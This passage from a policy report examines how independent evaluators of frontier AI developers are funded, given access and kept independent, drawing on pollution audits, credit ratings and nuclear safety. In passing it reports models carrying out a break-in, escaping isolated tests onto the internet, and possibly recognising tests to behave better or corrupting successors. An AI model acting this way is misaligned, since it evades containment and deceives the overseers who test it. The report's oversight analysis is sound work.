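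Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to it for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old rules. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool of money raised for the study.
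- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the limit for dust and soot from their boilers, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent were over it. Suspiciously, 73 percent of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with only 19 percent of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

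Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining the new system. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39 percent of dust readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the repeat readings.

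About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants in the old one. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came mainly from the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1 percent of readings cuts it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so those plants had the most reason to clean up.

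The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, though the researchers did not randomise that step separately. They think the parts depend on one another. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, an audit firm would profit from being known as lenient even if someone checked its readings often. An AI fund that changed only who pays the evaluators might therefore achieve much less than the Gujarat system did.

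AI tests are also harder to check than measurements of chimney emissions. Gujarat had legal limits and standard equipment, but two competent teams can get different results from the same AI model because one of them wrote better prompts. Paying evaluators to agree with each other could lead them all to run the same narrow test. Gujarat also had a regulator that acted on bad findings. In the year before the study, it cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants. No American authority can do anything comparable to an AI developer after a bad report. It seems reasonable to expect the same reforms to make reports on AI more honest, but it is less certain that they would make models safer.

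### When borrowers began to pay for their ratings

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. They used to charge investors for these ratings, but in the early 1970s they began to charge the borrowers instead. Moody's switched first, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the grades the two agencies gave the same bonds. While only Moody's charged borrowers, S&P's grades were lower. After S&P switched, its grades rose to the level of Moody's.

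S&P's grades rose only for bonds where it had more reason to be generous, because it expected a larger fee or because the borrower was weaker. That makes it less likely that S&P was simply correcting grades that had been too harsh. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar pattern in Strobl and Xia's comparison of two agencies rating the same companies. Ratings from the agency that charged borrowers differed more from those of the agency that charged investors when the first agency had more business at stake.

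Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that failed to get a top grade from one rating agency would go to another that would give it, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

Charging the people who rely on an evaluation would be hard in AI. An insurer or a large customer could pay for its own evaluation of a model, but most of the people a dangerous model might harm are not buying anything. People can also easily use published results without paying, which is one common explanation for why credit rating agencies stopped relying on fees from investors.

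### Who pays for AI evaluations now

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68 percent of the 519 evaluations internally, and outsiders ran the other 166 or so. A few outside evaluators appear repeatedly, and some of them take money from developers whose models they help evaluate. The rest of the funding comes mostly from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. These figures weight every evaluation equally, so an outside test of whether a model helps with pathogens counts the same as an internal coding test. They also exclude undisclosed funding.

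*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has said it takes no money from frontier developers. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a report that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. Even so, Anthropic announced that October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. This is only one case, but Anthropic evidently thought it worthwhile to keep working with an evaluator that had criticized its report.

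Refusing developers' money does not remove every tie to them. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face hack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR's spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. A rule on when evaluators must step aside could deal with such ties.

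Anthropic is also paying one of its evaluators. In September, it announced that a team from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

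In October Anthropic wrote that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially. Accenture takes in around $70 billion a year, so it can easily afford to lose one client, but size alone does not guarantee an auditor's independence. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000. That was under 1 percent of the firm's revenue, but Enron was a very important client for the partners who handled it. Anthropic could be similarly important to the Accenture staff who work inside it.

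### Other ways to pay

The table compares the main arrangements that developers use or that people have proposed.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can end the money | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct contract | The developer | The developer | Strict evaluators lose clients |
| Free access, no fee | The developer, unless a law or code decides | The evaluator's other funders, though the developer can end access | Few outsiders can afford the work |
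| Philanthropy | Donors choose whom to fund, and developers whom to let in | The donors | A few donors decide which dangers get attention |
| Voluntary industry fund | The fund | Any developer can withdraw its share | Developers may leave after a bad report |
| Compulsory industry fund | An independent administrator | The legislature | It needs a law |
| Federal clearinghouse with opt-in fees | The clearinghouse | Any developer can opt out | Careless developers stay out, and politicians may interfere |
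| Industry pays only for shared tools | A separate evaluation body | Developers for the tools, other funders for the standards | Other funders may not pay enough |
| Public money | A public agency | The legislature or the agency's superiors | Budget cuts, low salaries and political pressure |

**Free access and philanthropy** usually go together, because an evaluator that charges no fee needs money from somewhere else. Suppose a donor gives an evaluator $2 million a year to study one developer's models. If the developer shuts the evaluator out, the donor will probably stop paying, so the developer can impose the same $3.2 million loss as before even though it paid the evaluator nothing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

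**A voluntary fund** avoids much of this pressure. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each developer pay 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, or about $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies at the time. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate them after a set period. The formula would need adjusting, because a developer that rents its computers has much less capital spending than one that builds data centres.

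Koivula and Tlaie use TÜV, the German inspection organisation, as their example to follow. After a boiler explosion at a brewery killed someone in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. This shows that an industry can pay for serious inspections. But those owners wanted accurate inspections because a bad boiler could destroy their own factories, whereas most of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people outside the company that built it.

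A voluntary fund also shifts some of the pressure to its managers. Suppose one developer contributes $10 million of the $50 million a fund spends each year. If a bad report raises the chance that this developer leaves by 10 percentage points, the fund loses an average of $4 million over four years. An auditor that does 4 percent of the fund's work bears $160,000 of that loss, a twentieth of what it risked under a direct contract. But the managers face the whole $4 million loss, and they choose the developer's next auditor.

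Paying evaluators in advance would help protect their independence. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, through a trust that began with $130 million for six years. Meta cannot take that money back, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on Meta for more when the money runs low, so a trust only postpones the board's dependence on the company.

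Kalkar and colleagues prefer a compulsory fund. (Some of them work for organisations that promote or carry out independent evaluation, a field that would get more business from such a fund.) Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a plan of the tests they would run, and an independent administrator would compare prices only among the plans that were good enough. The administrator would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of the work. They would earn no more for a favourable result or for finding extra failures, because paying for failures would give them a reason to exaggerate. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it could not pick a replacement.

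Kalkar and colleagues would also reserve part of the fund for repeating tests, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto the repeats. Their proposal resembles the Gujarat system but doesn't tie evaluators' pay to accuracy. Leaving that out seems wise while nobody knows the right answer to many AI tests.

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from developers that opted in, and assign an auditor to each audit. They acknowledge that the president now has more power over federal agencies, and an official could use the assignments to favour the president's allies. Random assignment among qualified auditors, as in Gujarat, would make this harder.

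Another weakness of opt-in fees is that the developers who most need an audit are the least likely to pay. A government could give them a reason to join by offering something in return. In May 2026, Connecticut passed a law for a small pilot scheme that lets companies that pass verification use the result as evidence in civil lawsuits. Such a reward also makes a lenient report more valuable to developers, so it is safer when they cannot choose the auditor.

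**Paying only for tools** would keep industry money away from the most important decision, which is how to define "safe" and "tested". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy propose that developers fund shared testing equipment, perhaps through the engineering consortium MLCommons, and that only money from outside the industry pay for writing those definitions. This division is sensible because a biased definition does more harm than a biased evaluator, spoiling every report that relies on it rather than just one. However, the tools also affect what evaluators can find. If developers pay for a test environment that contains no hospital computers, nobody using it will learn whether a model can attack a hospital.

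Public money could pay for the definitions and much else. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) treats frontier tests as a public good, like the measurement standards that governments already fund, and calls for public institutes that recruit and pay top experts. Government pay scales would make that difficult. Government and industry could also share the funding, as they do for the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. It gets its money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry, and it keeps the committees that review its research separate from its sponsors. An AI institute with two kinds of funder could survive a quarrel with one of them, provided neither supplied nearly all the money.

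### Who counts as an auditor

A fund can only assign auditors if somebody has decided who is qualified. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Joint Commitment does not specify who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both meet the commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules would probably bring it business. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), whose writer has a similar interest, warns that careless auditors will undercut careful ones. Their concerns are still reasonable, because auditors in Gujarat were selling reports for less than the measurements cost.

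Several states have started to write rules. A law that California passed in September 2026 lets organisations earn an official designation by showing "expertise, independence, and documented methods", but does not require developers to use a designated organisation. Another Californian law requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Illinois goes further by requiring large frontier developers, from 2028, to undergo a yearly audit of catastrophic risks by auditors who are competent and financially independent of them. These rules will take effect too late to cover the auditors that the six signatories hire this month.

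Most audits will need a team, because few people know both AI and auditing. Kalkar and colleagues would approve evaluators only for particular kinds of work, so an organisation qualified to assess AI tutors in schools would need separate approval to test hacking ability. They would also test evaluators by slipping cases with known answers into their ordinary work, as forensic laboratories do with their examiners. For AI, someone could plant a hidden flaw in a model and see whether the auditor finds it.

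*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence. Evaluators should have full control over what they write, should disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, and should avoid both significant business ties to the developer and any payment that depends on the result. Kalkar and colleagues add that evaluators should not sell the developer advice on fixing what they find. US financial auditors must describe in writing any relationship that might affect their independence, before they take a job and every year afterwards. An AI developer could ask its evaluator for the same statement and publish it.

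Very strict rules on independence would leave almost nobody to do the work, because most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for a developer or have friends who do. Kalkar and colleagues quote a warning from the Center for Democracy and Technology that this overlap could produce a "monoculture" in which evaluators and developers share the same ideas about risk. A team that includes people from other fields, such as hospital security or accident investigation, may be more useful than one whose members have only sold their shares in developers.

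### What the signatories could do now

The Joint Commitment puts its signatories in much the same position as the plants in Gujarat's old system, except that the old system certified its auditors. Without waiting for a law, a company could improve on this by signing a four-year audit contract that it has no right to cancel. This would remove the $3.2 million penalty while the contract lasts. But if the auditor hopes for a second contract on the same terms, and a bad report lowers the chance of getting it by 40 percentage points, the auditor's expected loss is $3.2 million again. The contract should therefore rule out renewal.

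Ruling out renewal would not be enough if the auditor wanted work from the other signatories. Gujarat limited each audit firm to three years at a plant, but auditors still had a reason to be lenient because a reputation for leniency could win them business elsewhere. The six companies could deal with this by asking one independent non-profit to assign all their auditors and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. A company that preferred to choose its own auditor would then have to explain why.

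## Letting outside evaluators into the company

Even an evaluator with secure funding needs access from the developer. A developer that hosts evaluators lets them test models, read records and question staff, often from a desk in its own offices. Some developers may grant a lot of this access and others very little, but both can call the arrangement "embedded evaluation".

### What each kind of access reveals

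Suppose outsiders want to know whether a model can break into a hospital's computers. One success in a realistic test would show that it can, but failures are harder to interpret. A model that succeeds in 2 percent of attempts has a 36 percent chance of failing 50 times in a row, but less than a 2 percent chance of failing 200 times in a row. A developer that limits testers to 50 attempts could unintentionally hide the danger. Testers also need a version without safeguards to find out what a criminal who got around the safeguards could do.

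More attempts do not help if the model recognises the test and behaves better than usual. If the developer lets evaluators read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, they can look there for signs of this.

Some dangers arise long before a model is finished. Apollo Research, which looks for models that secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in. A model used only inside a company might also try to corrupt its successor. To check for that, evaluators have to see unreleased models and how staff use them.

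Internal documents show what the company believed when it made a decision. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

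Documents can also mislead an evaluator, because they describe how a safeguard should work. A policy may require two managers to approve every release, but an evaluator can only find out whether they do by checking the release records or asking the managers. For a review in October 2025, METR combined Anthropic's existing internal documents with written answers and interviews with key employees. An engineer might mention in an interview that a monitoring system fails under heavy use, a problem nobody had written down. The engineer could be wrong, so the evaluator also needs the system's logs.

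Incident records are the best evidence of how safeguards work outside tests. They can show what went wrong, how long it took anyone to notice and what the company changed afterwards. But a company that monitors its models badly will record few incidents, so a short list is reassuring only if the evaluator has tested the monitoring.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level adds to the access auditors had at the one before.

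| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they may miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model over a remote connection, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policy | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
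| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some of the model's inner workings, samples of training logs, past incidents, interviews across departments | Sloppy safety work; cherry-picked results; policies that staff ignore | Problems in systems they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to every model, decision and relevant member of staff, and to internal messages about safety | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
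| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks on the computer chips | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Tricks that nobody has thought of yet | Several million dollars a year |

After a three-week AAL-1 audit, an auditor could report finding no evidence that a model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could confirm that the company reported its own test results accurately and followed its release rules. Neither auditor could rule out that the company had a secret model. AAL-4 is for cases where each side expects the other to cheat, such as an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

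In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if someone invested in the necessary tools soon. They described their cost estimates as very uncertain.

An assurance level measures the auditor's confidence in the findings, but a buyer could easily mistake it for a safety rating. An AAL-3 audit might conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. A low-level audit can also mislead, because the auditor may correctly report that the main product is well controlled without having seen a riskier version, with wider permissions, that the company's engineers use.

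### How developers describe outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own safety group, published *Third-Party Assessments* in August 2025, before the break-ins of the following summer. The paper describes three uses for outside evaluators. They can confirm the developer's work, for instance by repeating a test whose result fell close to a danger threshold. They can apply their own methods, including attempts to defeat the safeguards. Or they can supply expertise the company lacks, such as knowledge of pathogens.

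These are sensible uses, and the Forum is frank about the limits of each, noting for example that the most dangerous ways to attack a model may be discovered only after release. But in its account, developers keep most of the control. They bring in outsiders where they consider it "appropriate", and the outsiders get "only the minimum information necessary". The Forum also accepts that sufficiently independent employees could do some of the open-ended testing. Its key elements of a good assessment include expertise and the ability to protect secrets, but not a right to publish, so a developer could do everything the Forum describes without the public learning anything.

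The Forum was describing what its members did or were considering, and it acknowledged that no technical standards existed. But better standards would not fix one flaw in the "minimum necessary" rule. Somebody has to decide what is necessary, and an evaluator cannot ask for a record it does not know exists. AAL-3 reverses the rule by letting auditors look at anything unless there is a good reason to stop them.

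### The open letter of September 2026

In September 2026 the heads of five companies called for embedded evaluators: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Amodei and Altman both promised "employee-like access". On 18 September more than 100 people responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several organisations that might do the evaluating.

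The signatories do not want a developer to own or govern its evaluator. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down and later became one of OpenAI's evaluators. A purchase would have broken the signatories' condition, though the condition does not address an evaluator that hopes for such an offer.

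An evaluator should also have no other "significant" commercial business with the developer. The signatories do not define "significant", so an evaluator would be wise to publish the sums involved and let readers judge. The ban on payment that depends on the findings is clearer. It rules out a bonus for a favorable report, and its wording also covers non-monetary rewards, which could include a promise of more access if the first report is favorable.

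Editorial control means the evaluator decides what its report concludes, even if the company points out mistakes. The signatories want evaluators to publish their methods and findings, what access they had and the terms they worked under. The company may remove material only temporarily and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. That list is reasonable, but "intellectual property" could cover nearly everything a developer knows about training a model.

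The other conditions include access like that of a senior employee who does similar work, private conversations with staff, a direct line to the board, and protection from being sued or losing funding after an unwelcome report. Nobody has to meet these conditions at present, but SAFA plans to certify auditors, which might make some of them binding.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

Of the five companies whose leaders made the calls, Anthropic and OpenAI have since named evaluators and published terms. Google, Microsoft and SpaceX do not appear to have done so by early December. The table leaves out the Accenture team at Anthropic and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also evaluates Anthropic's models.

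| Host | Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | METR | The risks of Anthropic's models, including how far AI speeds up its research | Six people with employee-like access; Anthropic can remove sensitive details but not veto the conclusions |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; conversations mainly with approved staff |
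| OpenAI | METR | Bad behaviour by models in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

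Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) provide the details for Anthropic. OpenAI announced its four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and the evaluators described their own terms.

The fullest account is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves each member of the team. Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Disagreements can go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

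In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

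Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, fairly concludes that OpenAI has plausibly met the terms it signed at the White House and chose credible evaluators without being forced to, but has not kept Altman's promise. On the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, the pilots seem to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Transluce has six weeks, which is typical of AAL-1 and too short for AAL-2, but it can read more records from earlier training and tests than AAL-1 requires.

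### Secrets and drafts

Readers may have to take much of an outside evaluator's report on trust. METR's first big report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens by disclosing that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made deletions, and describe in general terms what was missing.

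Anthropic said it was removing information that could "accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable safety concern, because METR was assessing the danger of faster AI research. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and readers cannot tell which motive Anthropic had. A second evaluator or a government testing body with the same access could read the full version and state whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

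A more troubling restriction in OpenAI's agreement with Transluce bars publication of any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Test versions of OpenAI's models carried out the Hugging Face break-in. If Transluce found the same tendency in another internal model, it could tell OpenAI's safety committee but not the people at risk.

Apollo accepted an unusual restriction on publishing what OpenAI employees tell it. OpenAI must formally confirm the information, or Apollo must establish it some other way. The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks, but it also means that if an engineer says somebody switched off a monitor for a weekend, OpenAI can stop Apollo from publishing that unless Apollo finds other evidence. Apollo may still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and how the refusal limited its conclusions. Apollo considers this right essential, according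 to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

A company should see a draft before publication, since evaluators make mistakes and may reveal a security flaw by accident. But a long review can delay warnings. If a developer plans to release a model in three weeks and has eight weeks to review the report, customers could get the model five weeks before they get the warning. A two-week limit would leave time to correct errors, and the contract could let the evaluator publish its main conclusion immediately if it finds an urgent danger.

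Letting outsiders in also creates security risks. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. OpenAI reported that its models got onto the public internet during tests that the security firm Irregular had meant to keep isolated. Developers have dealt with part of the problem by lending evaluators company equipment and having them work on site. But a company that controls the equipment may be able to watch the tests and train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments that prevent leaks and stop the developer from watching. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models that no customer used.

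### The hope of being invited back

Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a larger assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. This is a sensible way to start, though it means Transluce will write its first report while waiting to learn how much access it will get for the second. That puts pressure on Transluce to please OpenAI, even without a fee.

METR is in a stronger position because it works inside two rival companies and raised about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026. Neither company could put it out of business by shutting it out. It has also continued to disagree with them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but said Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning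 threshold. A newer evaluator with a single host would find it harder to disagree with that host in writing.

### Evaluators who think alike

Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR and other evaluators for ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Many in the movement consider advanced AI a threat to humanity's survival. Critics also object to evaluators' personal ties to developers, and one Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to judge its models.

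The two complaints point in opposite directions. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe will tend to write a harsher report, while someone with friends at the company will tend to write a kinder one. Nobody should assume that the two cancel out. Shared beliefs probably do more to determine which questions evaluators ask. All four of OpenAI's pilots concern alignment, such as whether models deceive or can escape monitoring. That is a reasonable priority after the Hugging Face break-in, but it leaves out how often a model writes insecure software, which an executive at the defence contractor Booz Allen told Curi that many evaluations fail to measure. (Booz Allen sells evaluations itself.)

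It makes more sense to judge evaluators by their work than to exclude them for their beliefs, which would be unfair. If an evaluator publishes its methods, a sceptic can repeat the test and see whether the result holds. The open letter's signatories also ask developers to host several evaluators with different views and to let them publish their disagreements, which would make a shared blind spot easier to find.

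### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. By 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had relayed reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

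ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the firings. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI models monitorable, and the researchers wrote to OpenAI's oversight groups that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

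OpenAI may have a good case. A company that lets outsiders see its records has to control what leaves and how, or it will stop giving them access. Most employers would discipline someone who sent payroll files to an auditor's private email address, even if the auditor was entitled to see them. OpenAI may also have legal reasons not to discuss former employees in detail.

The researchers may have a good case too. Employees assigned to talk to an evaluator need to know in advance what is off limits. If a company enforces a vague rule after an embarrassing investigation, other employees will tell evaluators less than the rule allows. News of the firings came about five weeks after METR published its report on the break-in. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove that the two are connected.

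To decide between them, an outsider would need to know what the three shared, what METR had permission to see, which written rule they broke and whether OpenAI had let colleagues do the same. OpenAI did not give these details when it defended the firings. The case therefore does not establish that OpenAI punishes people for helping evaluators, and the company signed a new agreement with METR the following month. But it does show a gap in the open letter, whose signatories ask for evaluators to be protected from retaliation but not the employees who talk to them. An approved list like the one in Apollo's agreement gives some protection to the people on it, who know they may speak, but the employee with the most serious concerns may not be on it.

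### Terms to look for in a contract

A reader who finds a published agreement between a developer and an evaluator can check it for these terms:

- **Access:** The evaluator can see unreleased models, incident records and internal messages about safety, and it publishes a list of any requests the company refused.
- **Staff:** Any employee may talk to the evaluator in private, and the company promises in writing not to punish anyone for doing so within stated rules.
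- **Review:** The company has a fixed number of days to comment on a draft and may remove only specified kinds of information.
- **Deletions:** The evaluator may say what kind of evidence is missing and whether its conclusions depend on it, and someone outside the company reads the full version.
- **Internal models:** The evaluator may warn the public about a serious danger from a model that the company has not released.
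- **Ties:** The evaluator discloses its funders, its other business with the company, and any staff who recently worked there or have close relatives there.
- **Ending:** The company cannot cut off access early without publishing its reasons, and future access does not depend on what the report concludes.

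## Designing an industry standards body

A contract between one developer and one evaluator binds only those two, and the developer can ask for weaker terms next time. A standards body could write one set of terms for everyone. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning such a body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Companies in other industries have made similar attempts, some much more successful than others.

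### Six choices

The founders of such a body have six main decisions to make.

- Who appoints the board? Outsiders can hold most of the seats and still lack control. Suppose six outsiders sit with five company executives, and new standards need a two-thirds majority, which is eight votes. Any four members can then block a standard, so the executives can do it with one vote to spare.
- Who must join? If membership is voluntary, the most dangerous company may stay out.
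- Who writes the standards? Engineers at the member companies know the most, but they also know which rules their employers would fail.
- What does the body publish? Members are more candid in private, but secrecy leaves the public with only the body's word.
- What happens to a member that breaks a rule? The penalty could be anything from a private letter to expulsion.
- What public backstop is there? A public backstop is a government power that takes effect if the private body or its members fail, such as a regulator's power to close a factory.

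### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor's core melted. A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators made a similar mistake but corrected it in time. Nobody had passed an effective warning on to Three Mile Island. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards, and by December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

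The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to inspect each nuclear plant about every two years. Some of the inspectors work at other companies' plants, so they know what to look for. The team spends about two weeks watching the staff work, and INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. The chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, so a bad grade is embarrassing. It can also cost a company money, because the utilities' jointly owned insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. The insurer also requires INPO membership. Between inspections, INPO collects reports of malfunctions and sends the lessons to every plant.

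In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains why the utilities accepted this. A serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so each company had a reason to care how the others were run. Even so, INPO took years to gain much authority. It repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in the 1980s, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner a scathing letter, and its two top executives soon left.

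The industry's record improved a great deal. James Ellis, then INPO's president, told the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that a typical American plant had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, and that most plants now had none. But INPO wasn't the only reason. The NRC tightened its rules over the same period and stationed its own inspectors at the plants, and owners earned more when a reactor ran without interruption. The system also missed serious corrosion at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a steel lining less than a centimetre thick.

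Utility executives sit on INPO's board, so it is not independent of the industry. It also keeps its plant reports confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold copies that INPO had given it. This secrecy is easier to accept because the NRC publishes findings from its own inspections. American AI developers have no comparable public inspector. They also compete for the same customers, whereas most American utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly and lost little by sharing their practices with other utilities.

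The oil industry's experience shows that much of this is hard to copy. The commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon spill recommended a safety institute modelled on INPO. It warned that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, was poorly suited to host the institute because it also lobbied for oil companies. The industry set up its new safety centre inside the association anyway.

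### Chemicals

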